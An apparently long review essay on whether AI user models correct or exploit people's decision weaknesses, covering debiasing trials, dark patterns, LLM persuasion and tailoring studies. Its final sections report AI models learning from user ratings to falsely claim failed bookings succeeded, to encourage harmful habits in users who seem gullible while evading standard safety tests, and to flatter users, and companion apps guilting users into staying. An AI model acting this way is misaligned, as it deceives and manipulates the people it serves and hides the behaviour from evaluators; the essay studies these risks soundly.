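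The competition's organisers drew a different lesson in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which concludes that designs based on mathematical models of choice worked best. The winning design used CATIE, a model that combines several behavioural tendencies, and Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) says it beat designs based on Q-learning and on intuition alone. Yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say their hand-written program beat every other entry. The most likely explanation is that CATIE won among the schedules fixed in advance, while the hand-written program belonged to a separate track whose entries could react to each pick. If so, a good model helped when designers had to fix the schedule beforehand, and a simple rule did very well when it could respond to the player.

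### Why helping can be harder, or easier

Exploiting a user's cognitive weaknesses can be easier than correcting them, even when both uses share a user model. A system that helps a user has to know whether they would regret a purchase, while one that exploits them does not. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment. People judged cases, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact about the case had counted. Using the decisions of 272 people, Li and Yin trained one network for each of four tasks to predict what a person would decide given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. A program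 then altered the scores until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The altered scores still had to support the AI's recommendation.

For the harmful use, the researchers could easily specify the target, such as "high" for every man and "low" for every woman in the income task. The altered explanations made new participants' decisions significantly less fair, on at least one of two measures, in three of the four tasks. For the helpful use, the target was the right answer, which a real adviser doesn't have, so Li and Yin had to estimate it with a separate method that combined the AI's recommendation with a human's independent judgement. With those estimates as targets, people became more accurate in three of the four tasks.

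Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones, whichever purpose they served. Even the helpful version replaced the scores computed from the AI with invented ones, and El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation. The experiment shows that one model can make people's decisions better or worse, but it improved them by misleading people, whereas Ana's reminder would have to work while telling her the truth.

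Some corrections need no user model. The assistant could hold every clothing order until the next morning, which would interrupt Ana's hurried purchases even if nobody had noticed them. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes other measures that treat everyone alike. For instance, drivers tend to misjudge fuel savings when labels give miles per gallon. Going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon looks like a big improvement, but it saves about 0.9 gallons over 100 miles, less than the 1.25 gallons saved by going from 16 to 20. People see this more easily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles.

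Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found their average effect was close to zero after correcting for unpublished failures. A waiting period on every order would also inconvenience everyone, including a customer whose only winter coat was stolen that afternoon. A good user model would let the assistant delay only the orders customers are likely to regret.

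A label alone, such as "prone to scarcity bias", may not be much use for helping someone or selling to them. To sell to Ana, the company needs to know which message influences her, how strongly and when. The adversaries in the choice and response tasks used a network that contained no named biases. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that such a network implicitly captures something like the traditional biases, and leave the relationship between the two for future research.

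A helper needs to offer Ana something better to do. *Adieu Bias* (2024), a study of training in reasoning, discusses earlier work in which people tried to solve a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Telling them only whether their answer was right did not significantly improve their accuracy. Many people seem to sense that their first answer is wrong but don't know how to reach the correct one. By the same logic, telling Ana "you have a scarcity bias" would help her less than telling her "last time you waited a day, you found the same coat elsewhere".

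Language models can list the known biases but may still misjudge the effect of a correction. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports an experiment in which reframing a news issue improved conservative readers' ratings of it, including perceived bias and trust. Language models standing in for those readers overestimated the improvement in perceived bias and perceived completeness, but their estimates for trust and openness to the article's perspective were statistically comparable to the human results. The study concludes that language models don't yet model human psychology well enough to correct bias without supervision. An assistant that relied on its own prediction of how Ana would react to a reminder might make the same kind of error.

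### Evidence that correction works

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce bias. In two experiments, people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players investigated a mystery and made judgements that revealed their biases. They then learned how biased they had been and practised on new problems. The researchers measured bias with questionnaires before the training, right after it, and two or three months later.

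| Biases covered | Training | Reduction right after | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others, favouring evidence for one's own view, blaming character for what circumstances caused | Game | 46% | 35% after two months |
| | Video | 19% | 20% after two months |
| Relying too much on a first number, judging probability by resemblance, assuming that others think alike | Game | 32% | 24% after three months |
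| | Video | 26% | 19% after three months |

These effects are large for one session, but neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice explain the game's advantage, but the game also took twice as long as the video and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out. In the second experiment, the game gave extra practice to players who gave biased answers. Its lead over the video was still smaller than in the first experiment, and only marginally significant after three months. Because the two experiments covered different biases, this is weak evidence against such tailoring and almost none for it.

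People might also do well on a bias questionnaire without changing how they make decisions. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training affected a decision that students did not connect with it. As part of a course, 290 business students in Paris decided whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case made racing look attractive, but a careful reading of two graphs showed that the engine would almost certainly fail. Some students had already trained with the game from the first experiment, and others had signed up for a later session. Racing was the choice of 72.2% of the untrained students and 58.8% of the trained students.

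The students had picked their own sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but Sellier and colleagues still found an effect of training after adjusting for this. Although training helped, most trained students still made the wrong decision, which was to race. The share was 63.2% among those who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier and 56.8% among those who had trained within the previous 11 days, which was not a significant difference.

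Correction is easier to judge when the mistake is a false belief, because the standard is the same for everyone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to each person. The researchers reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted at least two months.

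Those figures are now in some doubt, and *Science*, which published the study, has attached a formal warning to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and problems with the public data made some of the values hard to reproduce. They posted corrected data in September 2026, and *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses. *Just the facts* adds support for the finding with a further experiment on 1,297 people using eight versions of the dialogue, in which the effect held up under most of the changes.

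These dialogues use a narrower kind of personal information than a model of Ana's haste would. The assistant has to know what someone believes and why, which the person can tell it, but it doesn't need to estimate how they tend to misjudge things. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues describe their conversations about election denial as "belief-tailored" in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*. The method has no obvious counterpart for Ana's decision about the coat, because there is no public fact about whether she should buy it.

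Few trials have tested debiasing tailored to a person's own estimated weaknesses. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) proposed that AI systems should observe people, detect their biases and help to reduce them. They noted that casinos and advertisers already exploit the same biases. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment. More recent work is similar but does not test the idea. The 2026 news study, for example, looked at reactions across a political group and did not fit the correction to each reader.

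A direct test of whether modeling a person's errors helps correct them would need at least three randomly assigned groups. One would get no correction, another a standard reminder to wait before buying, and another a reminder timed and worded by a model of each person's own errors. Researchers would then compare how many purchases people regretted over the following months. Without the standard reminder, they could not tell whether a benefit came from personalization or from any reminder to wait. No published trial of a conversational assistant appears to have made that comparison.

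## What exploitation gains from generic tricks and from knowledge of the person

The case for restricting user models depends partly on how many more sales a company makes by aiming its low-stock notices at people like Ana instead of showing them to everyone.

Suppose 30% of customers buy a coat when they see no notice, 40% buy when everyone sees the same notice, and 42% buy when a user model chooses who sees it and when. The targeted notices raise sales by 12 points, but the user model accounts for only 2 of them. An experiment can measure those 2 points only if it includes a group in which everyone sees the same notice. Several well-known experiments lack such a group and instead compare a tailored message with no message, with a message tailored to somebody else, or with a human persuader.

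### Techniques that work on most people

Most dark patterns need no information about the visitor, because they rely on biases that nearly everyone has. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues, 2024) discusses the default effect and the framing effect, for example. The default effect is the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, so a cookie banner with tracking already switched on collects consent from people who would never have switched it on themselves. The framing effect is the tendency to judge the same option differently depending on its description. If the only way to refuse a paid service is a button that reads "I don't want to protect my data", refusing feels like a loss, even though the person keeps her money and loses nothing.

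Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered a data protection plan of doubtful value to 1,963 American adults, who believed they would have to pay for it after a free period. One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A mild version labelled accepting as the recommended option and made people click through extra screens to refuse. One of those screens had a button much like the one above. With this version, 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version also made people sit through several screens about identity theft and then asked a confusing final question, and 41.9% accepted.

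People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. The mild version provoked no backlash, whereas the aggressive version made many people angry. Under these designs, tripling the price did not significantly reduce how many people signed up.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Messages that urged people to act now did not increase sign-ups, which seems to conflict with Ana's case, since urgency works on her. But the average effect could be zero either because nobody reacts to urgency or because it hurries some people into buying and drives a similar number away. A user model would be valuable to a seller only in the second case.

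Chatbots can also steer people without modeling their weaknesses. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two providers of the same index fund. One provider might take 1 euro from every payment and 4% of the final value, while the other takes 3 euros and 1%. Someone who pays in 100 euros at a time keeps (100 − 1) × 0.96 = 95.04 euros of each payment with the first provider and (100 − 3) × 0.99 = 96.03 with the second. Market gains and losses multiply both results equally, so the second provider is better whatever the market does. The first provider is better for payments below 67 euros. The right choice doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, but few people work it out unaided.

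Compared with people who got no advice, the share who chose the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points lower when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence on participants who learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers on commission also influenced people in both directions, but less. Greubel and colleagues did not vary what the chatbot knew about the investor, so these effects are all part of the generic baseline.

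In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much manipulative tactics add to the influence of an assistant with a hidden aim. Their 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third also secretly promoted a harmful option but had a list of established psychological tactics it could use.

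In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, they did so in about 42% of cases with each manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. The list of tactics therefore made no clear difference to what people chose, but it did make the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim.

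The third assistant chose its own tactics and rarely used the kind of pressure that works on Ana. It used urgency in 3% of its replies about money and relied far more on pleasant feelings. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by trusting the assistant. Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that made people easier to steer and found that lower self-esteem went with worse financial choices. This is weak evidence, because they examined many traits and most of the other links they reported could easily be due to chance.

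Political experiments show how persuasive a language model's untailored arguments can be. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely by supplying more information. The conspiracy dialogues seem to work the same way. According to *Just the facts*, they lost much of their effect when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Removing the instruction to persuade but keeping the facts made no detectable difference. Facts that persuade one person tend to persuade most people, which leaves less for a user model to add.

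### Fitting the message to personality and background

The best-known evidence that knowing about a person makes persuasion more effective comes from advertising. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from the pages people had liked, since some pages are more popular with extraverts and others with introverts. For a beauty retailer, they wrote advertisements about dancing and being seen for extraverts, and quieter ones about understated beauty for introverts. Across the campaigns, advertisements matched to the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

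Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns did not assign people to advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members see each advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. The people who saw the matched version may therefore have been more likely to buy from the start. Matz and colleagues replied that this sorting was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but only an experiment with random assignment could show it.

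Even if the effect is real, only the third campaign helps show what a user model adds, because it compared a matched advertisement with the company's standard one. The other two compared a matched advertisement with a mismatched one. An extravert may find an advertisement written for introverts dull, which would make the matched version look good by comparison.

Language models make it easy for a company to tailor a text to each reader. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. From this study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 when it had the personal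 information, and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuading someone.

These two figures describe the same result. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which corresponds to a chance of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%, about 14 percentage points higher than before.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to human debaters without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without the information. It is often misread as the effect of the information alone. GPT-4 without the information also did better than the humans, by a smaller margin that could have been chance. The effect of the information is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, and with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could estimate that difference only roughly.

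In a larger 2024 experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political details. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then compared many possible sources of persuasive power in experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political positions. Giving a model personal details, or training it to use them, added less than one percentage point on average. Other changes mattered more. A conversation moved people further than a single message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as half. More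 than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Argyle (2025) reports an experiment in which neither tailored messages nor a conversation did much better than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues got a conflicting result for conversation, but they also found that tailoring adds little.

Dalmiere and colleagues found that even a capable model can fail to persuade people when it has personal information about them. They gave 835 people texts on ten political questions. GPT-4's texts, which drew on each reader's profile, moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. They also gave the profiles to two versions of a much smaller model, and the version trained on persuasive arguments did better than the one without this training. The experiment had no untailored versions of the texts, so it can't show what the profiles contributed.

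These studies measured opinions, but Ana's assistant tries to get money from her. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) studied donations. Each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with a quite different profile.

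In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts matched to the reader raised no more money than generic posts, and posts matched to someone else raised less. If Caffier and colleagues had compared only the matched and mismatched posts, as two of the Facebook campaigns did, they would have concluded that tailoring worked. In the second experiment, with 642 people, matched posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

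The second experiment kept the AI posts from the first but replaced the human posts with new ones, whose writers each addressed people like themselves. The new posts may explain why tailoring produced a gain, although the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. Readers of the AI posts rated the matched and generic versions almost the same, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

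The largest figures in this literature come from comparisons with something other than a good generic message.

| Study | What the system knew | What the tailored message competed with | Difference in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Pages liked on Facebook | Mostly advertisements for the opposite personality | Up to 50% more purchases |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Demographics and politics | Human debaters without this information | 81.2% higher odds |
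| Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024 | Demographics and politics | Generic messages from the same model | None (1.4 points lower, possibly chance) |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025 | Personal details | The same approach without them | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | None that was significant |
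| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | Generic posts | 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |

### Reacting to the person during the conversation

Ana's willingness to buy changes over the evening, but a profile of her age and politics doesn't capture those changes. A system that could detect when she was wavering might gain more than one that had only the profile.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sensed but Not Told*, using a virtual reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants had four short spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied since its last message. During the first two conversations, participants did not know the model could receive such data.

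In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants shifted toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

This is a large effect for so few people, but the bodily data may not have caused it. The model was also told to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to it whenever it received the data, but not otherwise. With the data and instructions, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, and people may simply find a chatbot more persuasive when it makes statements.

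A pilot study by Wei and colleagues makes it harder to separate the two. Four researchers judged whether replies seemed to adapt to the person's emotions. They thought nearly all replies written with both the data and the instructions did, compared with 15% of those written with the instructions alone and 3% of those written with the data alone. The data and the instructions evidently work together, but the judges were looking for visible adaptation, and a reply can visibly adapt to a feeling the person doesn't have. An experiment could address this by keeping the instructions and secretly giving the model another participant's heartbeat. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its persuasiveness would not depend on reading the person's own emotions.

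Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants about the sensing. After that, the advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. Disclosure may have caused the drop, but the announcement always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain it. The shift in people's opinions did not shrink in the same way. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

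### Covert influence over eight weeks

Each of these experiments took less than an afternoon, but Ana has used her assistant for a year. Over that much time, a system could use subtler pushes, and many small ones might add up.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

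The result is evidence against the fear that influence is powerful because it is hidden. It doesn't show that openness makes an argument stronger, because the two groups also heard different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, and few people chat about that in an ordinary week, whereas the open conversation was entirely about economic policy.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI now persuades people better than experts do in experiments, but has had no visible effect on real politics. People in an experiment have agreed to read and reply, while people elsewhere can ignore the message or close the window.

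A shopping assistant faces neither obstacle. Ana raises the subject herself every time she looks at a coat, she is already paying attention, and the assistant needs to affect one decision within the next few minutes rather than change a settled opinion. The eight-week trial is therefore good news about covert political persuasion, but we can't infer much about sales from it. Salvi and colleagues tested a situation closer to Ana's in a 2026 experiment cited by Greubel and colleagues. Persuasive chatbots got more people to choose sponsored products, and openly labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

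### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as success. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders. The outcomes included changed opinions, stated intentions, actual compliance and readers' ratings of how convincing a message was. Ratings can overstate real influence, because readers can call a message convincing without changing their minds or acting on it. One of Wei and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot made valid points but kept the same opinion. Several of the positive findings on tailoring rely on such ratings. Only one of the 12 pooled comparisons involved any personal information, so the meta-analysis can't show how much such information adds.

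Results differ even among studies that used real money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the models raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and talking it over with ChatGPT or another person did not change what they gave. The models' role was to raise money in the first study and to give advice in the second. A shopping assistant can shift between these roles without the user noticing.

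Effects on opinions may not predict effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and reports sizeable effects on political actions, but no evidence that these were correlated with the effects on opinions. If the same holds for shopping, the many null results on tailored political messages are poor evidence about whether tailored selling works.

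Results also conflict because the generic messages differ in quality. A strong generic message already persuades most of the people who are open to persuasion. A model that has given someone the six best facts about a policy may gain little by adding that the policy suits people her age. Tailoring would look more useful when compared with a weak message, such as a 280-character appeal by an amateur writer. This could help explain why Caffier and colleagues found a gain in the experiment with lay writers but none in the one whose human writers had academic training.

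The most important difference is the kind of personal information used. Nearly all these studies used demographics, politics or personality, which are only indirect evidence of how someone responds to influence.

Suppose a shop has two equally common types of customer. A low-stock notice gets 60% of the first type to buy, and praise from other customers gets 40%. For the second type, the figures are reversed. If the shop sends everyone the same message, 50% buy, whichever message it picks. If it always knew each customer's type, it could send the more effective message and 60% would buy. If age and personality identified the type correctly 55% of the time, 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 40% = 51% would buy, a gain of one percentage point over sending everyone the same message. If a record of past responses identified the type correctly 90% of the time, 58% would buy.

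| How often the shop identifies the type correctly | Share of customers who buy |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 55% | 51% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | 60% |

A user model is worth a lot to a seller only if people differ greatly in what moves them and the seller can tell from the data what moves each person. The gains in the political experiments could be small because people respond much alike, in which case even a perfect model of Ana would add little. They could equally be small because people differ in ways that demographics predict poorly. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because they didn't measure how each person had responded to different kinds of message before.

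In the calculation, a customer who gets the wrong message is less likely to buy. In the donation experiments, readers also found AI posts written for somebody else less persuasive than generic ones. A seller with a poor user model may therefore do worse than one with none, and would have reason to collect more data until the model improved.

The exercise trial of persuasion profiles used measured responses, but only a few per person, and could not isolate what the profile added. An assistant that has handled a year of someone's shopping could have hundreds of observations, including the time of day, the wording they saw and whether they returned the item. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a conversational assistant with such a record sells more than the same assistant with a strong generic pitch.

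Much of the research on tailoring also used outdated models, either GPT-4 or others that were current no later than the spring of 2025. Newer models may make better use of a long record, but they may also write better generic messages, which would leave the record less to add. It is therefore hard to predict whether tailoring will add more or less with newer models.

Timing is also largely untested. The tailored messages in the political and charity studies differed in content, and people read them at times set by the experimenters. Ana's weakness depends on the moment, so the same true sentence about two remaining coats might have no effect at noon and a large one after ten in the evening, and the assistant could choose when to mention it. The choice task run by Dezfouli and colleagues suggests that timing can be powerful, but it doesn't show how much of that power comes from tracking the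 individual.

Researchers have good reason to avoid the experiment that would settle this question, because it would mean pushing people at their weakest moments to spend their own money on purchases they regret. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and excluded people at risk of distress, and Wei and colleagues tested only everyday opinions. A company with a shopping assistant could run a version of the experiment as an ordinary sales test, showing half its customers the standard notice and the other half one selected by the user model, and it would not have to publish the result.

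## How a helpful assistant comes to exploit what it knows

A company may deliberately test what makes its customers buy, but an assistant can also start exploiting its users without anyone planning it. Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant began keeping notes about her only to give her better budgeting advice. The notes could still end up costing her money, depending on how the company trains the assistant, what it wants users to do, who pays the company and who else obtains the data.

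### Training on user approval

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training an assistant to earn good ratings makes the rating the objective, or U in the formula for choosing a message. The ratings cost the company nothing, and training on them seems to give people what they want, but people sometimes approve of replies that harm them. If Ana badly wants a coat that would break her limit and the assistant tells her to go ahead, she may well give it a thumbs up.

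Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, in four kinds of conversation. It counselled people with problems such as gambling, smoking or overspending, advised people who were tempted to try something risky, answered political questions, and booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Language models also played the users, writing their messages and rating each reply from 1 to 10. The training repeated the same steps many times:

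1. The model held a new batch of conversations.
2. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs up and thumbs down.
3. They trained the model to write more replies like the good examples and fewer like the bad ones.

At first every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model told users it had gone through, because they disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool fail. When one simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the trained model called the plan clever.

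Not everyone in counselling would realistically reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. Each user came with a page of notes, labelled as the AI's memory, that described the person's job, history and character. Most were independent people who gave good ratings to good advice. The others, called "gameable" in the paper, rewarded encouragement of their bad habits, and their notes suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. When the researchers showed the trained model two users who differed only in their character traits, it helped one and harmed the other.

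The exploitation develops without anyone intending harm. The developer wants satisfied users, and the model gets the highest total rating by giving each group of users what that group approves of.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful counselling, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the filter had trouble recognising as harmful.

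Testing the finished model didn't reliably expose the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, it scored no differently from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests don't include a user whose notes trigger the bad behaviour. When the researchers had a version of the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

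The main limitation is that the researchers told the simulated users how to react, so the experiments show what training does if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many real people do. Some details were also far-fetched, such as the tool that never worked. The models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. On the first point, Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users who reward harmful advice is enough. That is fair, although real ratings are also sparser and noisier than simulated ones. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can't adapt to their individual weaknesses.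 The experiments are good evidence that approval training can produce targeted exploitation, but very little evidence of how often it has done so in assistants that people use.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a milder form of the same problem, and assistants already in use show it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026), a study from MIT and Penn State, examined whether assistants become more sycophantic when they know the user. For two weeks, 38 American college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending about 90 messages each.

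The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas. They had adapted the dilemmas from an internet forum whose readers had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A language model classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

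Each model answered with no context, with a student's entire two-week conversation, and with a short memory profile condensed from it. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the long conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
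| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation, even though it contained less information. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than any information the models had about the student. Separating the two effects would require giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile.

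Other results also suggest that the models weren't exploiting anything particular to the student. Long conversations unrelated to the user raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models the researchers checked for this, a more accurate picture of a student's personality was not associated with more flattery.

Knowledge of the person did matter for politics. The researchers asked two of the models to explain government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. A student's conversation history made no difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the student's politics scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than those from a model that had inferred nothing.

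If Ana asks whether it was wrong to go over her limit for a coat, an assistant with a memory profile of her may be more likely to tell her not to worry. That would be pleasant to hear but make the limit easier to break next time. The company only wants the assistant's replies to feel personal, and users tend to like agreement. The evidence for this route is better than the evidence for approval training in one way, since the models were commercial and the conversations came from real people. But the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants directly. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context, so remembering a user doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic.

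### Keeping the user talking

A company may also want people to spend more time with its product. AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and their makers can earn more from subscriptions, purchases or advertising when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

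Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with replies that the researchers classed as manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described holding the user back by force. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

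The researchers then tried five such replies on 1,161 adults, who had each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. In the most effective one, the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they left. People then stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.2 after the neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained part of this effect, and enjoyment explained none. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

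The researchers told these people when to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. Staying another minute was also little trouble for them. The experiment shows that the replies delay an exit, but it doesn't show that they make people dependent on an app.

The apps in the audit needed almost no information about the user, since the researchers opened a new account or a new chat each time. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A companion app that could identify which users feel guilty easily might be more effective, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test that.

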